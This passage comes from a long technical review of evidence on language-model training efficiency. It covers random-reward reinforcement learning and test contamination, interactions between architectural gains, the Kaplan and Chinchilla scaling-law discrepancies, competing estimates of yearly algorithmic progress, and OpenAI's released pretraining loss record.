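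Shao and colleagues also found that training could make Qwen2.5-Math-7B write Python code more often while solving problems, although it cannot run the code. Before training, 65% of its answers included code. Those answers were correct 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Random rewards raised the share with code to about 96%. If the accuracy of each approach had stayed the same, that shift would have added about 10 points, nearly half of the gain. Simply making the model begin by saying it would use Python added 15 points. The same instruction lowered the Llama models' scores by more than 20 points.

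Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that test questions had leaked into the pretraining data. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, and Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Neither model completed any problems from a newer test. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on freshly generated arithmetic, only correct rewards gave steady gains.

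This is strong evidence that the model was trained on the test problems. It is weaker evidence that random rewards work by helping the model recall memorized answers, because long arithmetic expressions differ from competition problems in many other ways, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other.

### The dispute over clipping

Random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, and in GRPO the updates they produce should cancel out on average. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the remaining effect to clipping. A 20% limit lets a token's probability rise from 0.8 to 0.96, but from 0.01 to only 0.012. Clipping may therefore favour what the model already tends to do.

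Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found some evidence that the algorithm itself was a cause. With random rewards, two simpler algorithms left scores flat, while GRPO could raise or lower them considerably. On a simple choice problem without a language model, GRPO also drifted towards options that were already likely.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion about clipping in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scores often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. They also calculated that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part due to clipping. This calculation is less decisive than the runs, because the ordinary part averages out to zero under random rewards. The part due to clipping could therefore still dominate over many steps if it always pointed the same way.

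Chen and colleagues think that random rewards help models that are already strong at the task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on R1's outputs rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, before an unclipped run collapsed. They present this as evidence against contamination, but also report that both the original Llama model and its teacher show contamination on MATH-500. The starting score also looks low, because a much smaller model fine-tuned on R1's outputs scored 84.9% when Hochlehnert and colleagues let it write up to 32,768 tokens. Chen and colleagues stopped answers at 8,192 tokens, so their model may have gained partly by learning to finish within the limit.

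*Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports the idea that a model's prior ability at a task matters. Random and wrong rewards helped a Llama model on only two types of logic task, and the paper attributes such results to how well a model can already do the task when given several tries.

### Later tests and larger models

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, avoided leaked questions by generating new ones. They took one saved copy of OLMo-2 7B from the end of pretraining on general web text and another from slightly later, after the model had started on a more selective mixture with task-focused data. They then trained both copies on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each set of answers.

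When the later copy wrote the answers, the earlier copy gained 2.9 points on average and the later copy gained 13.7. Random rewards can therefore help outside the Qwen family and without leaked questions, but how much they help depends heavily on the preceding training.

The study's most striking figures need more caution. With answers from the earlier copy, the best of the later copy's 16 runs rose from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Identifying the best run requires checking answers, which brings back the information that the random rewards left out.

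*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes the cause as unsettled because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The explanations are also compatible, since the same model can have seen the test, have a useful habit that it applies inconsistently, and start with a prompt that hides its ability.

Evidence from larger models is limited. Chen and colleagues saw early gains from random rewards on QwQ-32B, but this is another Qwen model, and they tested it on old AIME problems. *LUMOS* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on ordinary rewards, using OLMo-2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning did better in mathematics, but not consistently in programming. Given four tries at each problem, the largest model scored 62.2 and 44.0 on two coding tests after supervised fine-tuning, and 61.6 and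 41.0 after reinforcement learning.

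## Why separate gains do not multiply, and why they change with scale

Most of the studies described so far tested one change at a time, but a modern language model combines dozens of them. Separate gains multiply only if each one stays the same when the other changes are present and when the training run gets bigger. Under those conditions, a 2× optimizer and a 3× architecture would together make training 6× as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues tested both conditions on small models and found problems with each. The second version of their paper, from November 2026, revised several of the original totals.

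### Changes that overlap

An ablation removes or reverts one component to measure what it contributed. Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and swapped in older components one at a time. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant, then compared how much compute each needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that all the variants could reach. At this high loss, a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 0.5%, compared with about 4% at the NanoGPT speedrun's target.

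| Modern component | What it replaced | Separate gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rescaling inputs before attention | Rescaling after attention | 1.87× |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation | GeLU activation | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm | Layer normalization | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate decay | Inverse-square-root decay | Under 1.05× |

If these separate gains multiplied, the total would be 3.55×. But when Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with all the old components at once, the modern Transformer was only 1.33× as efficient as the Retro one.

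They made the same comparison with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the standard design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, but a modern Transformer was 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to swapping car parts. A Ford Model T engine might run worse in a modern car than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so someone who swapped one part at a time would overestimate how much each new part had improved the car. Similarly, Adam makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used other optimizers.

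The two comparisons provide less evidence than they appear to. The prediction of 21.7× already includes the 3.55×, and both predictions are about 2.7 times too high, so the LSTM comparison mostly repeats the first result. The 1.33× comes from curves fitted across many model sizes. When Gundlach and colleagues used individual training curves instead, the modern Transformer was 2.7× as efficient as the Retro one, and the prediction of 3.55× was only about 1.3 times too high. Multiplying separate gains probably overestimates the total, but it's unclear by how much.

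Interactions are also easy to mismeasure. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) tested whether removing part of the attention mechanism changed the benefit of a data treatment. The two models used the same random seed, but 53 of their 140 shared tensors (arrays of parameters) started with different values because the software drew random numbers in a different order. After the researchers copied the starting values from one model to the other, the estimated interaction changed from −0.69 to +0.07, indistinguishable from zero.

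In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, the gains from better data and better model recipes also overlapped, giving about 15× together instead of 44×. Yet the two improvements hardly interacted in the same experiment. The sum of a fixed effect for each dataset and one for each recipe explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores.

These findings can both be true if gains depend on compute. Let f(C) be the gain from the first change when the old method uses compute C. After that change, training takes only C/f(C), so the second gain, g, applies at this smaller amount:

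total gain = f(C) × g(C/f(C))

In this experiment, the old recipe and data used 10^19 FLOP. Better data alone cut that 12-fold, to about 8 × 10^17 FLOP, so the data gain should be multiplied by the recipe's gain at that smaller scale, not its gain at 10^19 FLOP. If better recipes help less in smaller runs, the total will fall short of 44× even if the recipe and data don't interfere with each other.

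### How a gain grows with compute

To see how gains change with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers of up to 29 million. For each design they took the best loss at each level of compute and fitted the curve

L = E + kC^(−s)

where E is the irreducible loss, which they fixed at 1.9. The exponent s sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one.

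Suppose that the old method has the constants k₁ and s₁, and the new method has k₂ and s₂. If the new method uses compute C, the old one needs an amount C₁ that satisfies k₁C₁^(−s₁) = k₂C^(−s₂). Solving for C₁ and dividing by C gives

gain = (k₁/k₂)^(1/s₁) × C^(s₂/s₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the two curves are parallel lines. With exponents of 0.067 and 0.093, the gain is proportional to C^0.39, so it grows about 2.4-fold each time compute increases tenfold.

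The Transformer was thus 7.9× as efficient as the LSTM at a loss of 5.3, and 29× at a loss of 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute researchers used in 2017 gives a gain of about 77×. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* estimates 20× to 50× from the translation results in the original Transformer paper. For example, the larger Transformer took 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP to train and performed about as well as an ensemble of convolutional networks that took 1.2 × 10^21. These results come from a different task and compare the Transformer with a different architecture, but they also suggest that the gain was well above 7.9× for the larger models of the time.

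Most of the other changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested gave gains that changed little with scale. The modern and Retro Transformers had nearly parallel curves, and so did Transformers trained with AdamW and with plain gradient descent. Some gains may shrink with scale, as Muon's advantage over AdamW did in some tests. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study claiming that filtering training data helps at low compute but that, with enough compute, it is best not to filter.

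### Why Kaplan's allocation was wrong

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size for a given amount of compute, C, grows as C^0.73. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues' Chinchilla paper estimated that it grows as about C^0.50. With 100 times the compute, Kaplan's rule gives a model 29 times as large, trained on 3.5 times as much text. Chinchilla's rule increases both tenfold.

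Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the difference came from learning-rate schedules, because Kaplan's group had not fitted the decay to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this with more than 900 training runs on models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They first reproduced Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, which he and his colleagues had lowered to 0.73 by adjusting for batch size. Then they corrected one thing after another. On one of their two datasets, the exponent changed as follows:

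| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
| --- | --- |
| Close copy of Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Also counting the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warmup for small models | 0.60 |
| Also fitting the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimizer for each model size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The last layer, which turns the model's output into a probability for every possible token, does most of the arithmetic in a very small model. Leaving it out understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and 90% for the smallest. Kaplan's warmup lasted about 1.6 billion tokens, longer than some small models should have trained in total. His batches of half a million tokens left small models with only a few hundred training steps. Learning-rate decay mattered little, and the final set-up matched Chinchilla's exponent without decay.

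*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) puts more weight on how Kaplan's group counted parameters. Kaplan's group left out embeddings, which make up about half of a model with 10 million other parameters but a negligible share of a very large one. Pearce and Song used Chinchilla's loss formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan had studied, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78 when they counted parameters Kaplan's way. They also trained five tiny models and got an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without embeddings.

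The two papers weight the causes differently, partly because they start from different numbers. Pearce and Song tried to explain the adjusted exponent of 0.73, while Porian and colleagues started from the original 0.88. Pearce and Song also did not examine warmup. But both papers recovered an exponent of about 0.5, and both rejected Hoffmann's explanation.

Kaplan's errors affected small models most. According to Porian and colleagues, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest budgets but made little difference at the largest. A flaw in the training setup whose effect shrinks with scale can therefore distort a scaling exponent, even when every measured loss is accurate.

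### What was wrong with Chinchilla's own fit

Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how best to divide training compute between model size and data. Two of them gave about 20 tokens per parameter. The third fitted the formula L(N, D) = E + a/N^p + b/D^q, where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. At the compute used for Chinchilla, this fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter.

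Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues investigated the mismatch in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They didn't have the data, so they recovered it for 240 training runs from a chart in the original paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their new fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

| | E | a | p | b | q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
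| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

Hoffmann's group confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early because they had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up. The program adjusts the constants until further changes hardly reduce the error, and averaging made the numbers so small that it reached this point too soon. Stopping early also made the results look far too certain. The paper gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, while Hoffmann's group probably had fewer than 500.

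The published paper also rounded q from 0.2849 to 0.28, which raises the data term by about 13% at 100 billion training tokens.

Later fits may have the same fault. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) also averages the errors and runs a similar program with default settings, which it describes as common practice.

### What the better allocation was worth

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to Chinchilla's allocation without training any models. They took Chinchilla's formula as true, worked out the loss under Kaplan's allocation, and then found how much compute the best allocation would need to match it. However, they used the rounded constants from the original paper. Repeating the calculation with Besiroglu and colleagues' constants gives a smaller gain in large runs:

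| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain with the rounded constants | Gain with the refitted constants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^16 | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| 10^18 | 1.1× | 1.1× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× | 1.1× |
| 10^22 | 3.4× | 2.2× |
| 10^24 | 18× | 7.8× |

Here the gain changes with compute in a more complicated way than it did for the LSTM. The two rules nearly agree around 10^18 to 10^20 FLOP and diverge above that. Under Kaplan's rule, a developer with 10^24 FLOP would train a 1.2-trillion-parameter model on only 140 billion tokens, about 0.1 tokens per parameter.

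The formula may not be accurate for a run with so few tokens per parameter. Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit because the losses were unusually high, and all five had fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter. If larger models also have unusually high losses at such low ratios, Kaplan's rule would be even worse than the table suggests. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that formulas fitted to runs with a single token-to-parameter ratio predict poorly at other ratios. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different formula. When both formulas were fitted to a sparse set of runs and extrapolated far beyond it, the new formula's error was about a sixth of the Chinchilla formula's, but with a full set of runs the two errors were nearly equal.

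### How the reference model changes the rate

Gains that grow with compute create a problem for anyone trying to measure a yearly rate of progress. Suppose a company finds a good recipe for a mixture-of-experts Transformer and never improves it, but trains with 4.2 times as much compute each year, which is the historical trend for notable models. An analyst could compare its models with any of three older methods:

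- **LSTMs:** the gain grows by about 63% a year, according to Gundlach and colleagues. If it starts at 1,000×, it reaches about 2,660× two years later.
- **Ordinary dense Transformers:** the gain stays at about 2×, so measured progress is zero.
- **Transformers scaled by Kaplan's rule:** the gain hardly changes between 10^18 and 10^20 FLOP and then rises quickly.

The company has invented nothing in any of these cases. The 63% is a real saving compared with training ever-larger LSTMs, but nobody was going to do that. Any difference in slope between the old and new methods will produce this problem, whatever the exact figures.

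Because gains depend on scale, past progress also looks smaller at a fixed amount of compute. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper, Forethought gives a total efficiency gain between 2017 and 2025 of 21,400× if compute grows as it did historically, but 155× if it stays at 10^18 FLOP. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months in the first case and every 13 months in the second. Most of the 155× comes from replacing LSTMs, so progress after that change would look much slower.

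Forethought also argues that the zero in the second comparison is too low. Gundlach and colleagues treated the mixture-of-experts gain as a constant of at most 2×. Tian and colleagues measured over 7× at around 10^22 FLOP, and another study estimated 20× at 10^20 FLOP; in both, the gain grew with compute. In the second version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues accept that newer ways of scaling up the number of experts may be scale-dependent, but note that these fall outside the 2012 to 2023 period they studied.

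### How far to trust the LSTM result

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the changes they studied had made training 3,360× as efficient by 2023. The first version of their paper and their 2026 ICML abstract both gave 6,930×. Compared with an earlier historical estimate of 22,000×, the revised figure leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained, instead of about 3. Most of the 3,360× comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the move to Chinchilla's allocation. Using the smaller Chinchilla gain in the table above would mainly change how the total divides between these two, because the experiments compared LSTMs with Transformers that already had a good allocation.

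The extrapolation is the main weakness. Epoch AI objects that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, and below 10^17 for LSTMs, while the conclusions reach 10^23. The extrapolation is even larger for LSTMs. If a Transformer trained with 10^23 FLOP is 1,000× as efficient as an LSTM, an LSTM would need 10^26 FLOP to match it, about a billion times as much as the largest LSTM in the experiments.

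Even the 29× figure relies on some extrapolation. By the 6ND rule, the largest LSTM used about 10^17 FLOP. The fitted curve puts its loss at about 4.8 at that point and doesn't reach 4.4 until about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. The published curves show the gain rising from about 7× to about 14× within the range tested for both designs. That is good evidence that the gain grows, but much weaker evidence that it keeps growing at the same pace across several more orders of magnitude.

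In the second version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues tested how the total gain changes when the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents is 25% larger or smaller, keeping the losses at 10^16 FLOP as measured. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. A change of that size in the difference is quite possible, since it would move one exponent by 0.0065, and Porian and colleagues found values from 0.092 to 0.106 for Transformers alone.

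The LSTM may also have had worse settings than the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues used one basic single-layer design and excluded variants developed after 2018. They took most of the settings from a well-tuned 2017 recipe, but that recipe used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network to prevent overfitting. Removing dropout lowered the loss of a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. On the fitted LSTM curve, that improvement is equivalent to about 8× the compute, as much as the entire Transformer gain at a loss of 5.3. Other overlooked settings could have effects just as large.

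A setting that helped every LSTM equally would reduce the gain without changing how fast it grows. A setting that became worse as the model grew would be a bigger problem, because it would flatten the LSTM's curve. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate at 11 widths, but in runs only 5% of the Chinchilla-optimal length, and the best rate for such short runs may not be best for full ones. They also let the LSTM learn from connections across only 32 tokens at a time, compared with 128 for the Transformer.

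Some checks support them. A two-layer LSTM did worse than the single-layer one at every size, and their Transformer's exponent agrees with Porian and colleagues' results. They acknowledge that better hyperparameters could still narrow the gap or change the slopes, and that the field took many years to find good ones for Transformers.

The experiments also leave out much of what developers have improved. They did not cover post-training or changes to the training data, and the totals exclude tokenizers. One study that Gundlach and colleagues cite found that an inefficient tokenizer can raise training costs by 68%. Epoch AI notes that models have recently become more capable without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

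Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning is scale-dependent too, because a model has to solve a problem at least occasionally before rewards can reinforce anything. But nobody has measured how its compute-equivalent gain changes with scale. An experiment would have to control for all the training stages that come before reinforcement learning, and there is no agreed test of how well the resulting skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

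## Estimating the yearly rate of algorithmic progress

Forecasters usually express algorithmic progress as a single rate, the factor by which the training compute needed for a given performance falls each year. Published estimates, including their error bars, range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Some of this spread is noise, but the methods also measure different things.

### Retraining old and new models

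The most direct method is to train an old design and a newer one to the same performance and compare how much computation each needs. Hernandez and Brown did this in 2020 for image classifiers. Their target was the accuracy AlexNet reached in 2012, when its top five guesses included the right label for 79.1% of test images. They trained later designs on the same dataset and noted when each first reached that accuracy. To calculate the computation used, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images and the number of passes through the dataset. The most efficient design, from 2019, gave the 44-fold reduction mentioned earlier, equivalent to 1.7× a year.

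The dataset stayed the same, so better data can't explain the gain, and nobody had to guess how much compute a company had used. But the result covers only one task, at a level of accuracy that soon became ordinary. Hernandez and Brown also found that in translation, the Transformer needed 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier, an efficiency gain of 3.9× a year.

Retraining language models gives similarly modest rates. In the experiment on old and new recipes described earlier, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found gains equivalent to 1.5× a year from data and 1.2× from recipes. The NanoGPT speedrun gave about 1.6×. All these models were small, though, and nobody can afford to retrain a series of frontier models this way, so estimates for larger models rely on what their developers have published.

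### A scaling law with a time term

In 2024 Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 published results for language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted versions of the Chinchilla formula in which parameters and tokens become more valuable every year:

L = E + a/(N·u^t)^p + b/(D·v^t)^q

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and u and v are the yearly improvement factors for parameters and tokens. If u is 1.5 and v is 2, a model built a year later reaches the same loss with two-thirds of the parameters and half the tokens. Since compute is proportional to N × D, the later model needs a third of the compute, so the rate of progress is u × v, or 3× a year.

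Ho and colleagues found that the compute requirement halved about every eight months, which is roughly a 3× gain a year. Other papers often quote their estimate as a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but that is only 2.5× a year over eleven years. A rate of 3× a year would compound to about 177,000×, so rounding the yearly rate can change the total eightfold.

The uncertainty in the fit is much larger than that. Anson Ho's 2026 survey for Epoch AI gives a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64× a year with updated data. One reason is that later models were also bigger and trained on more text, so few cases in the data separate the effect of the date from the effect of size. Ho reports that the split between u and v was unstable too. Most of the gain seemed to come from using data more efficiently, but small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse this. The total was steadier, and it hardly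 changed when Parker Whitfill found a bug in the code.

The formula also assumes that a year of progress improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale, so the time term includes part of any gain that depends on scale.

### When better-funded developers have better algorithms

Whitfill's more serious objection is to the assumption that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given date. Companies with more compute can also hire better researchers, and a developer with a good recipe has more reason to pay for a large run. The fit includes no measure of the quality of a developer's methods, so it attributes the effect of better methods to compute or to time.

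A made-up example shows how this can make progress look too slow. Every developer's algorithms improve by 3× a year, and the large developer's are always twice as good as the small one's:

| Model | Compute | Quality of algorithms | Effective compute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Year 1, small developer | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Year 1, large developer | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| Year 2, small developer | 100 | 3 | 300 |
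| Year 2, large developer | 1,000 | 6 | 6,000 |

An analyst knows each model's compute and performance but not the quality of its algorithms. Within each year, models with 10 times the compute have 20 times the effective compute, so the fit overestimates how much compute improves performance. Between the two models trained with 100 units of compute, effective compute rises only 1.5-fold, because the second comes from a weaker developer. Because of the overestimate, the fit treats that rise as equivalent to only 1.4 times as much compute, and the analyst reports algorithmic progress of 1.4× a year instead of 3×.

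The error goes the other way if the mix of developers changes. Suppose universities train all the first year's models, with 10 and 100 units of compute and a quality of 1. Companies train all the second year's, with 100 and 1,000 units and a quality of 6. The companies' algorithms were already twice as good as the universities' in the first year, but the companies published nothing then. The fit now estimates the effect of compute correctly, but it gives a rate of 6× a year because quality at 100 units rose sixfold. The companies' algorithms improved only 3×.

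Both mechanisms could affect the same dataset, and their net effect is hard to guess. Ho, whose own paper is the target, calls the objection potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" and writes that growth could be as much as 9× slower than the paper's estimate. If that refers to the exponential growth rate, the estimate would fall from 3× a year to about 1.13×. Comparing successive models from the same developer would remove any constant difference between developers, but the leading companies rarely disclose how much compute they used for their models.

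### The least compute that reaches a given score

Another approach avoids fitting a formula for loss. It works as follows:

1. Choose a score on a benchmark.
2. Find the first model that reached it, and note its training compute.
3. Add each later model that reached the score with less compute than any model before it.
4. Plot the logarithm of compute against release date and fit a straight line. The slope gives the yearly rate.

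Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, applied this to models from 2023 to 2025, at many scores. The compute figures were Epoch AI's estimates, and the scores came from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis that combines several benchmarks. The median slope was 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgement, was about 60×. For the following year, Scher expected about 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

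Such lines often rest on only a handful of models, so a few extreme slopes can dominate an average. Epoch AI notes that one score threshold gave 30,000× a year. If nine thresholds gave 16× and a tenth gave 30,000×, their geometric mean would be 34×, more than twice the median. Short gaps between releases can produce even more extreme yearly rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. If that reduction were repeated every month for a year, compute would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

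The method may also overestimate progress even without outliers. The first model to pass a threshold often passes it by a wide margin, so its developer used more compute than that score required. The next model can then look like a breakthrough just because it is smaller. Errors in the compute estimates add to this bias, because the method keeps only the lowest estimate so far, which will tend to fall by chance as more models come out.

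The compute figures are also incomplete. For a distilled model, they normally leave out the teacher's compute, and there is little public information on how much compute developers use in post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow pretraining. This work improves a newer model's score even when the compute used for it is missing from the total. Developers may also train specifically for the benchmarks. Ho thinks this should make people only slightly more sceptical that progress is fast, because models generalize to some extent.

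Comparing two models with similar training compute gives a less extreme result. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, scored much higher on MMLU than GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates the improvement at 2× to 5× a year, after accounting for how the scores of OpenAI's older models rose with compute.

### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Scher calls the 16× to 60× figure "catch-up" progress, which is how quickly the training compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. This differs from frontier progress, which is how much more a developer can get out of the largest training run it can afford.

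The compute needed to match an existing model can fall quickly even if methods at the frontier barely improve. Suppose a leading company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP. At a catch-up rate of 20× a year, a competitor could match it a year later with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. But the competitor may have saved compute by training on the leader's outputs, and it knew that the target was reachable and perhaps roughly how to reach it. The leader has no stronger model to learn from, so its next run of 10^26 FLOP won't necessarily be worth 2 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods.

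Frontier progress could also be the faster of the two. Some methods help only once a model is large or capable enough, and Ho suggests that reasoning training would probably have done little for GPT-2. A study of how little compute small models need to reach old scores would miss much of the benefit of such methods.

To measure the frontier rate directly, a company would have to scale up last year's methods until they matched this year's best model. If efficiency improved 10× a year, matching a 10^26 FLOP model would take a 10^27 FLOP run, which no company would pay for just to get a measurement. Companies can instead compare successive methods in smaller runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that they do this every few months, in which case their estimates would leave out most of the gain from scaling up old inventions.

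### Why the estimates disagree

Even one team using one broad approach can get quite different estimates. In 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated progress at 6× a year from a statistical model of benchmark scores, 20× from an alternative regression and 10× from comparing models directly. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, also in 2025, estimated 3× a year, with an interval from 2× to 40×.

Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI survey is 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. Unlike most of the estimates it draws on, this one is meant to include post-training and its compute. Ho describes the evidence as shoddy and says the guess might change from day to day. The main argument for a rate of at least several-fold a year is that different methods all show fast progress, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because most of the methods use overlapping sets of models and many of the same compute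 estimates.

Similar headline numbers can also be misleading. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes discusses three well-known estimates of 3× to 4× a year that seem to support each other. The first is Ho and colleagues' fit. The second, by Gundlach and colleagues, concerns the cost of using models, not training them. The third is a 2025 guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who also cites a 1.68× estimate his team published in 2020.

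Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their peak rate. The company buys more chips, communication between them becomes a bottleneck, and the rate drops to 40%. Its engineers then raise it back to 60%. An insider might reasonably call that a 1.5× improvement. But a forecaster who multiplies it by the growth in the number of chips will overstate the total, because each chip is only as efficient as it was before the purchase.

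The cost of matching GPT-2 fell 600-fold over seven years, which provides a rough check on the higher rates. Byrnes attributes 6× of that to cheaper hardware, leaving 100× for algorithms, data and software together, or 1.9× a year. A rate of 10× a year would have produced a ten-million-fold gain, so it can't describe the whole period at GPT-2's level of performance. It could still be right for recent years, or for abilities that depend on larger models and reinforcement learning.

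The table shows what each estimate holds fixed. The estimated rates are lowest when the training data or the recipe is held fixed and highest when everything can change.

| Estimate | Rate per year | Training data | Model size | Measure of performance | Post-training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hernandez and Brown, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | Fixed | Varies | AlexNet's accuracy | None |
| NanoGPT speedrun, 2019–2026 | 1.6× | Fixed | Fixed | Loss of 3.28 | None |
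| Patel and Han, new recipes only | 1.2× | Fixed | Varies | Ten benchmarks | None |
| Patel and Han, new data only | 1.5× | Varies | Varies | Ten benchmarks | None |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | About 3× | Quality varies, amount adjusted for | Adjusted for | Loss on standard texts | Excluded |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× to 20× | Varies | Varies | Combined benchmark scores | Partly included |
| Scher, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | Varies | Varies | Fixed scores on an index | Gains included, compute mostly missing |
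| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | Varies | Varies | No single measure | Included |

The rows also cover different periods and scales, so the differences between them can't all come from what they hold fixed.

### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, a kind of evidence that outsiders had lacked. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) presents them as part of a proposal to use loss in shared safety standards. All the losses were measured on the same held-out text from OpenAI's own code, using the models as they were before post-training.

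The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain fitted two joined straight lines to the record, leaving out an unreleased model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Under an ordinary scaling law, steady growth in compute would make each year's fall smaller than the last, so the acceleration needs an explanation.

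During the slow period, the loss fell less steadily than a straight line suggests. It dropped by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls between 2022 and early 2026, so it hardly changed for years after GPT-4. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart.

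Part of that plateau may come from the way OpenAI measured loss. The company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the record corrects for this. If the new tokens were 5% longer on average, a model that predicted the text as well as GPT-4 would have a loss per token of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference would hide two years of progress at the slower rate. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out dataset is small. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve may be an artefact, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this.

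The dataset consists of code, so a developer could lower the loss by training on more code without making training more efficient in general. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining.

The drop could be real without researchers having started to make discoveries seven times as fast. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a comment on the METR analysis, offers the simpler explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing. Once the company solved its pretraining problems, it could use all the improvements and chips at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition,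 which fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to the pace of research than either line. Assuming that OpenAI reached 0.76 by November 2026, that average is 0.05 to 0.06 a year, about a third of the recent rate.

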